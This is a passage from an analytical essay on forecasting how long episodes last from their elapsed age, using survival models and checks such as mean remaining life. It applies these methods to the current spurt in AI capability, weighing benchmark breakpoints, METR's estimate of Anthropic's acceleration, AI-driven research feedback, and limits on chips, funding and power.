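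A physical or financial limit sets an end date that nobody can extend, although the date may be uncertain. The generalized Pareto family can represent a maximum age, through a negative ξ, but not a shared end date. If a fund runs out of money in a particular year, all the projects that depend on it stop then, whatever their ages, and no single value of ξ describes that.

### Other curves with long tails

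Even if the hazard falls with age, it may not fall in the way the generalized Pareto curve requires. One alternative is the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply to determine how long something lasts. Its hazard rises at first and then falls. Karhade used another alternative, the *Weibull* distribution, whose survival function is exp[−(t/τ)^κ]. Its hazard rises with age if κ is above 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1.

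Some episodes may also never end. Researchers who study coups have to allow for this, because many countries seem to be at no risk of one. *Splitting it Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes software for *split-population* models, which jointly estimate the probability π that a case is at risk at all and the survival function S(t) of the cases that are. A case that ended at t contributes π times the density at t to the likelihood. A case still running at t contributes (1 − π) + πS(t), because it may be immune or may just not have ended yet.

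As the cases at risk drop out, the immune ones make up a growing share of the survivors, and the overall hazard falls. A model that doesn't account for immune cases averages over both groups, so it underestimates the hazard for those at risk and overestimates it for the rest. (The formula Beger and colleagues print for the share still at risk actually gives the immune share.)

Several curves can fit the same data, so a forecast depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Suppose a forecaster knows only that half of the rules of some kind end within two years and that one in six lasts more than ten. The heavy-tailed curve 1/(1 + t/24) fits both facts exactly. So do a log-normal curve whose hazard peaks at about two months and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.59. A split population also fits if 16% of the rules never end and the others have a constant hazard of 3.7% a month.

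| Median remaining (months) | New | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, α = 1 | 24 | 48 | 144 | 384 |
| Log-normal | 24 | 50 | 120 | 250 |
| Weibull | 24 | 54 | 89 | 132 |
| 16% never end | 24 | 35 | no end | no end |

The first three curves give nearly the same forecast for a two-year-old rule, but for a thirty-year-old rule their longest forecast is almost three times their shortest. In the split population, a rule that has lasted ten years has a 94% chance of being permanent, so its median remaining duration is infinite. The two known facts give no reason to prefer any of these forecasts over the others.

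More data would help, but perhaps less than expected. Beger and colleagues fitted their model to coups in 162 countries between 1960 and 2000, using a data set with 290 successful coups. They tried a Weibull curve and a log-logistic curve, whose hazard can peak like the log-normal's. The Akaike scores were 1,329.9 and 1,331.2 respectively, too close to choose between the curves.

Split-population models can mistake young episodes for ones that will never end. The software from Beger and colleagues starts by labelling every running episode as immune, and they warn that some of these will end later. If most episodes in a data set began recently, most of those labelled immune may only be new.

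### Checking against the record

A forecaster can quickly look for a Lindy effect by plotting the *mean remaining life*. For each age, this is the average time that episodes continued after reaching it. If durations follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with a slope of ξ/(1 − ξ), which is level when the hazard is constant. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) describes the usual interpretation, that a rising line suggests a heavy tail and a falling line suggests a light one.

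The five rules that ended after 2, 5, 9, 16 and 28 months lasted 12 months on average. Those that outlasted the first ending continued for another 12.5 months on average, and the averages after the next three endings are 12.7, 13 and 12, so the plot of mean remaining duration is almost level. Adding a sixth rule that lasted 60 months changes the averages to 20, 21.6, 23.3, 25.7, 28 and 32, a steady rise that corresponds to a ξ of about 0.3. As with Santa María, a single episode produces the apparent trend, and the smoothness of the line makes the trend look better supported than it is.

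Klar (2023) points out in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* that the plot is meaningless when the tail is so heavy that ξ is 1 or more, because the true mean is then infinite and the plotted line varies randomly however large the sample. The pooled lava domes, with a ξ of 1.54, are in that range. Plotting the median remaining duration avoids this problem, and the forecaster can read it off a survival curve that accounts for episodes that haven't ended.

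Klar proposes taking pairs of values that both exceed some threshold and dividing the difference between the two values by their sum. For a pure power law, the average ratio is the same at every threshold, about 0.39 for a tail exponent of 1 and 0.23 for an exponent of 2.

Klar plots the average ratio for 40 storm losses, a standard data set. Formal tests by earlier researchers had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution, with exponents estimated between 0.6 and 0.8. In Klar's plot, the average ratio falls from 0.45 for all the losses to 0.33 for the 15 largest and 0.16 for the 10 largest. Those values correspond to exponents of 0.79, 1.26 and 2.89, so the tail seems to get lighter further out, which is inconsistent with a Pareto distribution. The earlier tests' failure to reject a Pareto distribution doesn't show that the losses follow one, because tests on 40 observations had little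 power to reject it.

Another useful check is to plot the hazard directly. Doizé and colleagues do this for dry spells, plotting the chance that a spell ends the next day against its length so far, with bands for sampling error. If N spells have reached a given length and each has a chance q of ending the next day, the standard error of the observed share that end is √(q(1 − q)/N). With four spells left and a true chance of 25%, the standard error is 22 percentage points, so data from so few spells can rule out very little.

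One can check for mixed eras by calculating the hazard separately by start date. In the earlier two-era example, dividing the number of endings by the months at risk gives the following rates.

| Endings per month at risk | First six months of age | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier era | 8% | 8% |
| Later era | 33% | 33% |
| Both pooled | 17% | 10% |

Only the pooled row has an age effect. The forecaster should compare episodes of the same age, because recent ones can't have lasted long yet. The forecaster should also have a reason for the dividing date that doesn't come from the durations, such as a change of government, because anyone who tries enough dates will find one that seems to matter.

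Forecasters can easily check how much a forecast depends on the prior, but they often don't. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile goes seven and a half years without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. With data from only the last three such earthquakes, their flat prior on the logarithm of the rate gives 37.8%, while Laplace's rule gives 24%. With the last fourteen, the figures are 44.4% and 39.5%. If switching between two reasonable priors changes a forecast more than the episode's age does, the forecaster has learned very little from the age.

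The most demanding check is to make forecasts and compare their scores with those of a constant-hazard baseline. One common method is the logarithmic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The baseline should use the same past episodes, and if the record covers more than one era, a second baseline should use a separate constant hazard for each era.

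The forecasts also have to be about episodes that were not used to fit the model. Beger and colleagues fit their coup models to the years before 1996 and test them on the years from 1996 on. They recommend holding back a block of recent years rather than a random selection of cases, partly because a random selection can leak information about later endings into the data used for fitting. A split by date also tests whether the pattern has lasted, which a random split mostly hides.

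Scoring works slowly, especially for young episodes. Suppose the heavy-tailed curve 1/(1 + t/24) is true, with t in months, and the baseline is a constant hazard of 1/24 a month. The curve gives a new episode a 33% chance of ending within a year, and the baseline gives it 39%. The expected evidence would reach odds of 20 to 1 for the heavy tail only after almost 400 independent forecasts. For two-year-old episodes, the chances are 20% and 39%, and about 35 forecasts would be enough. A forecaster should therefore score old episodes separately, because the many young ones will obscure their results in a combined total. Under this curve, only half of all episodes reach the age of two, so getting those 35 forecasts takes about 70 episodes and three years of waiting.

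## What counts as an AI capability spurt, and how long have past ones lasted?

A *capability spurt* is a sustained period in which measured AI capability grows faster than before. Spurts are harder to count than eruptions or laws because nobody sees one begin. To find one, a researcher needs a measure of capability, a record of the earlier pace and a rule for deciding when the pace has changed. These choices affect how many spurts the researcher finds and how long they appear to last.

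### Measuring capability

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark tracks progress poorly over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

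σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the values that best match the known scores, of which there were 1,324, for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume steady growth. The ECI uses the same approach with a different unit. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150 points. One point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models.

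The other common measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 320 minutes in METR's revised estimates, Time Horizon 1.1. This number measures task length and doesn't indicate how long fast progress will last. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so on this measure a spurt is a period when they double faster than usual.

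### Jumps, spurts and growth spells

Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year until a new training method adds 6 points at once, after which it goes back to 8 a year. In the year of the jump it gains 14 points, the same as in the first year of a spurt at 14 points a year. The two cases differ in the second year, when the index gains 8 points after the jump but 14 in the spurt. A forecaster who mistakes the jump for a spurt will try to predict when the faster growth will end, although the index has already returned to 8 points a year.

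The economists Andrew Berg, Jonathan Ostry and Jeromin Zettelmeyer faced a similar problem with national economies in *What Makes Growth Sustained?* (2012), where they looked for breakpoints in the growth of 140 countries. A growth spell begins with a break upwards and ends with a break downwards, or is censored if the data run out first. They found that spells lasted longer in countries with more equal incomes, more democratic institutions and more stable economies, all of which a forecaster can observe without knowing a spell's age. Because they required at least several years between breakpoints, their data cannot show how likely a young spell is to end.

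The same idea works for AI, with one change. A spurt begins at a breakpoint where the pace of progress rises, and lasts until the next breakpoint, whether progress then slows down or speeds up again.

### The 2024 breakpoint

Epoch AI looked for a date when growth in ECI scores changed pace, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates and, for each one, fitted two straight lines that met on that date. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, an increase by a factor of 1.85 (90% range 1.3 to 3.1).

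Two lines describe the record better than one, though not overwhelmingly. The Akaike criterion favours two lines by a factor of 13.5. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines scored better on that criterion in 90% of samples and on the stricter Bayesian criterion in about 80%.

The start date of 8 April is a rough estimate. Its 90% range runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so on 5 December 2026 the spurt could be anywhere from 27 to 45 months old. All the formulas for forecasting from elapsed time treat the age s as known, as it is for a law or a Broadway play.

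The two lines must also meet, so they cannot represent a jump. If the record contains one, the best fit may bend upwards some time before it. This might explain why the fitted break comes five months before the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, and o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, released 12 weeks earlier. Even at the new pace of 15.5 points a year, scores would have risen only about 3.6 points in that time.

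Ho and colleagues found the same April break with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. Passing the threshold would have been only weak evidence of one. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Even if it caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had happened by only about 2.6.

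Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test because it scores predictions. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. It did this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

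Progress on the first three measures sped up. The curve that did best across them used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. So a jump and a spurt seem to have happened at about the same time. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions, or because there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

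The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by trial and reward. Abilities that are harder to check may not have had a spurt. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the separate lines on individual measures. If one of those curves is right, progress has been speeding up all along, and the spurt has no start date from which to measure its age.

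Growth in the time horizon also sped up, but the size of the increase depends on the tasks used to measure it. Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased by 40% in October 2024. METR's revised estimates, which use a new set of tasks, give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the previous set, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. METR thinks the new set is better. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured growth between them is faster even though the models are the same.

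### Did progress speed up again in late 2025?

The main evidence for a second breakpoint comes from one company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

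Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which includes models it has not released. On that index the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and different choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

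Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR may well have better grounds for its judgement than the published numbers, but readers cannot verify that.

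A jump is again a possible explanation. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single jump at Mythos could fit the public models alone, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fits well with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which would still be a spurt, but a smaller one.

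Epoch AI's public scores show only a weak second break. The record score rose by 12.8 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, then by 18.2 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the periods are instead divided at the next record, six weeks later, the second rate is only 1.2 times the first. Epoch AI describes the whole period since September 2024 as a straight line rising 14 points a year.

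The time horizon gives no clear support either. Kinniment and colleagues put its doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. That is longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) METR had found for the period since 2024, but the newer estimate is based on new, harder tasks, so the two figures aren't really comparable.

A test of AI research skill shows another break in late 2025. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 20 AI models designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments in every run, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one chip.

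The same model runs can show a spurt on one measure and not on another. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how many times more computing time the best expert needed than a model to reach the same score. In the leading models, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. When they compared final scores, regardless of how much computing time each model used, they found no break, and the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout.

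Google DeepMind's public scores show no speed-up after late 2025. On Epoch AI's list, the laboratory's best score rose from 132.7 in September 2024 to 153.1 in November 2025, or about 17.7 points a year. It then rose by only 1.6 points by the end of July 2026. Most of the models the laboratory released over that later period were from its smaller Flash line, so the scores may understate what it could do.

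These findings conflict less if each company has its own breakpoints, as nostalgebraist (2024) argues in a comment on METR's assessment, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress sped up by a factor of about two in 2024, and its models then led the field, so OpenAI's breakpoint became the industry's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Because the two speedups happened at different companies, the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024.

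Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year between July 2023 and September 2025, with no obvious change in 2024, and about 22 points a year from September 2025 to June 2026. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is the main cause of the present speed-up, perhaps 80% of it, although it accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for this view are redacted. The disagreement matters for forecasting durations because a speed-up caused by a single improvement in training would probably end differently from a self-reinforcing one.

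### Does the scale create the breakpoint?

Every claim about pace assumes that a one-point gain is the same increase in capability anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. Degrees on a thermometer are equal steps in temperature, but there is no reason to think that ten more points on a benchmark, or one more doubling of the time horizon, always adds the same amount of capability.

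Part of the scale is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by the same number, and dividing the slopes by it, leaves every predicted score unchanged, so they set the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark. A different choice would change the rates of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year but not their ratio, the speed-up of 1.85.

The choice of an S-shaped curve matters more, because it determines how far apart the models are. Another curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently. A curve that stretched all the distances below the April 2024 level by a factor of 1.85 would make growth steady and remove the breakpoint. Whether the time horizon shows a speedup also depends on the scale. A horizon that always doubles in seven months grows at a constant pace on a logarithmic scale, but grows faster every month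 when measured in minutes.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sped up at different times, which suggests that the scale is not the whole explanation. If the only cause were that points became easier to gain above about 127, every company's models should have sped up on passing that level. Anthropic's passed it in 2024 and kept their earlier pace for more than a year. The estimated size of the speed-up may still be wrong.

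### How many spurts have ended?

The available evidence allows several counts.

| Reading of the record | Ended | Still running on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One break, in April 2024 | None | One, 32 months old |
| Breaks in April 2024 and October 2025 | One, after 18 months | One, 14 months old |
| Each company counted separately | None | OpenAI's, since 2024, and Anthropic's, since late 2025 |
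| Smooth acceleration | No episodes | No episodes |

At most one spurt has therefore ended, and it ended because progress sped up. Nobody has yet recorded an AI spurt ending in a slowdown, at least on these measures. A forecaster who wants to know when progress will slow should treat the 18-month spurt as censored, because it had gone 18 months without slowing when progress sped up. Counting it as a slowdown would make slowdowns look more common than they have been. It does count as an ending if the forecast is only about how long the present pace will hold.

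The count is even less reliable because spurts are recognized late. Epoch AI's analysis of the April 2024 break used data up to December 2025, 20 months later. METR took 13 months to publish its finding about October 2025. Mowshowitz recalls that six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that one well-known forecaster had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

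Formal thresholds have not been much quicker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, says it is plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Another Anthropic threshold, for dramatic acceleration, requires progress at about twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reports that in early November the company expected that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra thinks it already had.

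The present spurt might therefore have ended some months ago without anyone knowing. A spurt that lasted only three or four months would probably never be recorded, because by the time enough data had accumulated to confirm the faster pace, it would look like a jump. The same bias affects the growth spells, because the minimum gap between breakpoints excludes short ones. In both cases, the recorded episodes are longer on average than all the episodes that occurred.

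### Leads at the top of the index

Because there are so few spurts to study, a forecaster might use a related series with more endings, such as how long each model keeps the highest ECI score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

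According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next 16 leads lasted between 16 and 104 days, with an average of 52. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026 and still held it in early August, so it counts as a censored lead of at least 54 days. One very long lead among many short ones looks like a heavy tail, and we can check this by using the dates to calculate the hazard at each age.

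| Time at the top | Hazard per day, without GPT-4 | Hazard per day, with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Days 31 to 60 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| After 60 days | 3.8% | 1.3% |

Without GPT-4, the hazard rises with age, the opposite of a Lindy effect. A new leader is fairly unlikely to be overtaken in its first month, presumably because rivals need time to prepare their next release. The durations also vary too little for a constant hazard, which would make their standard deviation about equal to their average. The actual standard deviation is 25 days, roughly half the average. Including GPT-4 is enough to make the hazard fall after 60 days instead of rising, much as one eruption at Santa María produced the heavy tail for silica-rich domes.

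A lack of close rivals explains GPT-4's long lead better. No other company's model from 2023 came within five points of GPT-4, so there was nobody to overtake it. Leads that began in 2024 averaged 66 days, and the completed ones that began in 2025 or 2026 averaged 44. The hazard seems to have risen over time as more companies caught up. Pooling the two eras then gives the false impression that leads become less likely to end as they age. But the earlier era has only one lead, so we can't rule out that GPT-4 was just an extreme case.

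The length of GPT-4's lead, 352 days, also depends on how one counts. Claude 3 Opus ended it by scoring 0.3 points more, although the 90% ranges for both models are more than six points wide. If Opus had scored slightly less, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days. Many changes of leader are also from one OpenAI model to another. Counted by company, OpenAI also led for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025. GPT-4's lead is then still the longest but no longer looks like an outlier, and the spread of durations is about what a constant hazard would produce.

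Even a clear heavy tail in the lead lengths would be weak evidence about spurts, because a model stays at the top for a long time when its rivals improve slowly. GPT-4 held the longest lead on record during a period of slow progress, and leads became short when progress was fast. The highest score on the index rose by only 1.4 points during GPT-4's lead and the 40 days after it.

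## How much longer should the present capability spurt be expected to last?

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index cover the 60 months from December 2021 to December 2026. Forecasting from elapsed time alone requires knowing how many times the pace changed in those months, and when. This section counts every stretch between two changes as an episode, including the slower one before April 2024, because otherwise there might be no finished episode to learn from. The forecasts are therefore for the next change of pace in either direction, so a short forecast could mean that either a slowdown or another speedup is near.

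### The forecast from age alone

If April 2024 was the only break, one episode has ended in 60 months. The common-rate model, in which all episodes share one unknown hazard, then gives a chance of 1/(1 + r/60) that the present pace lasts another r months. The median is another 60 months, lasting until December 2031, and the chance of another year is 60/72, or 83%. If October 2025 was also a break, two episodes have ended and that chance is squared. The median then falls to 25 months and the chance of another year to 69%.

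Gott's "same again" rule uses only the age of the present episode.

| Forecast | Median remaining (months) | Middle half of the forecast (months) | Chance of another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rate, one break | 60 | 20 to 180 | 83% |
| Common rate, two breaks | 25 | 9 to 60 | 69% |
| Same again, from April 2024 | 32 | 11 to 96 | 73% |
| Same again, from October 2025 | 14 | 5 to 42 | 54% |

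The medians range from just over a year to five years, mostly because of the disputed break in October 2025. The case for that break comes largely from METR's study of one company, Anthropic.

The start of the first episode is also unknown, because the slower pace was already under way when the record starts. This is not a problem under a constant hazard, since only the time under observation counts. But a longer record would change the estimates. METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2, from February 2019. If the pace did not change between then and December 2021, the total time under observation rises to 94 months and the common-rate medians rise to 94 and 39 months.

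The figures above use a prior that is flat on the logarithm of the hazard. Using a prior that is flat on the hazard itself has the same effect as adding one more break, so it cuts the one-break median from 60 months to 25.

If only slowdowns count as endings, none has been observed. Adding one imaginary ending, as Sevilla and Erdil suggest, gives an 83% chance of another year without a slowdown. We learn very little about AI from this figure, because it would be the same for anything observed for 60 months without a slowdown.

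### Two predictions of a slowdown

In February 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow back to seven-month doublings by 2027. Companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets, so they could increase it much faster than the budgets grew. A company can raise that share tenfold from 5% to 50%, for instance, but it cannot do so again. The post expected this expansion to last probably not much more than another year.

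By November the slowdown had not appeared. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and measurement error is unlikely to be masking a return to seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

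Comparisons across the whole record have a different problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress may therefore have been exaggerated while models were passing through that range, which the leading models are now well beyond.

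A slowdown of a few months would still be hard to detect. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead of every 3.5, after six months they would be shorter by a factor of 1.8, but the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve.

That estimate also shows how easily one measurement can change a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recalls a January prediction that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. They used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the January forecast looks better than the March one.

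Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, predicted a sharper slowdown than a return to the old pace. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put its turning point, after which monthly gains shrink, at 6 June 2025.

An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after that date, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve's ceiling therefore can't have been much above four and a half hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed five hours when the paper appeared. METR had warned against such fits, because the left side of an S-curve looks like exponential growth and tiny differences in the data can move the ceiling a lot.

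In Ge and colleagues' other model, an AI's time horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a reasoning factor, and each follows its own S-curve. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's old seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. Actual growth had not levelled off by November.

The fit also implied that the best years for improving basic ability were over, but much of the advantage of Anthropic's Mythos models seems to come from a larger base model. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin repeats a rumour that Mythos is about five times as large as the company's previous generation.

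Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to replace them, and part of their argument still holds. If progress comes from a series of techniques that each eventually stop producing gains, it slows unless new ones keep arriving. The hazard of a slowdown then depends on how soon the next technique arrives, and a curve fitted to the old techniques can't show that.

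### When AI speeds up AI research

The main argument for a further speed-up is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, as METR estimated, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

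The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, started from the 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations of various trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

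Their more detailed model gave a median of February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulation that did not match the speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from a small fraction of the simulations in a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up, so the simpler extrapolations deserve more weight.

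The same group had been more cautious in February. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Leaving aside any help from AI, they also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report used the decades without AGI as evidence, now breaks the feedback loop into stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He says more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough.

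To see what "strong enough" means, suppose each extra point of progress on some index leads to about f further points in the next round of research. If f is 0.6, one extra point leads to 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the first. Research ends up faster than before but eventually stops accelerating. If f is 1.2, each round adds more than the last. Since f is the product of the three stages, halving any one of them reduces f from 1.2 to 0.6.

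Davidson thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the link from labour to total effort, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. A doubling of the pace without a matching increase in chips rules out the strictest view of that bottleneck, but a chip shortage could still slow progress later. He concludes that runaway acceleration "could go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which would be another break in the trend.

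Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic's access to more chips for experiments is a likely cause of its acceleration. If so, less of the speed-up is self-reinforcing, and the pace depends more on the supply of chips. Wiblin adds that Anthropic's research staff had already grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. This is a reason to doubt that more labour always helps, although AI labour may be different because it is much cheaper and more plentiful.

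Judgement could also limit progress. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is hard to teach through reinforcement learning because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was right.

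Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks show how fast AI is improving at real research. He extrapolated a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models of September 2026, while OpenAI's internal records implied about 12 minutes. The tasks behind the two figures are very different, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where the case for acceleration is strongest. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October. This is more relevant here because a feedback loop depends on real research.

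### Chips, money, power and text

Wiblin reports that the world's available AI computing power triples each year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Diverting production from phones, games and ordinary computers explains part of the gap, but there is a limit to how much can be diverted. If AI used a quarter of the relevant production today, diversion could at most quadruple its supply, which would take about three and a half years if diversion multiplied supply by 1.5 each year. Wiblin expects AI to be taking a huge share of chips and memory by 2030, and thinks it reasonable to expect a slowdown after that unless a new source of growth appears.

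The shortage has already raised chip rental prices. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025, even though better chips were available. Progress has stayed fast despite this increase, so high rental prices are poor evidence that a slowdown has begun.

Funding looks like less of a constraint than it did in February. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, and says that data centres would need to bring in about that much revenue each year to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for over $200 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026. But two more doublings would take annual investment to $2.4 trillion, so revenue would have to keep growing very fast too. A bad year for revenue could bring the funding limit forward, however long the spurt has already lasted.

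The evidence on power and text is thinner. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025), a set of reading notes, gives projections that the largest training runs will need several gigawatts by 2030 and that developers will use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The power projection covers demand but not supply. Meta's Llama 4 used about 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) out of an estimated 300 trillion, so the amount of text used can double a little over three more times. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check needs much less human text, so the text limit probably threatens this spurt less than the chip limit does.

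### A decision to slow down

People can also end a spurt on purpose. According to Wiblin, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for ways to manage the speed of development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all said they wanted the capacity for a coordinated pause. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

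A six-week pause is too short to show up as a break in pace. A longer, industry-wide pause would show up, and how likely one is depends on incidents, politics and new evidence of danger. Faster progress probably makes such a pause more likely, so a speed-up could lead to the pause that ends it. Unlike a chip shortage, a pause may be followed by a jump in progress if companies have kept doing research in the meantime.

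### Turning the causes into hazards

Each cause has its own calendar, and those that slow progress need a separate hazard from those that speed it up.

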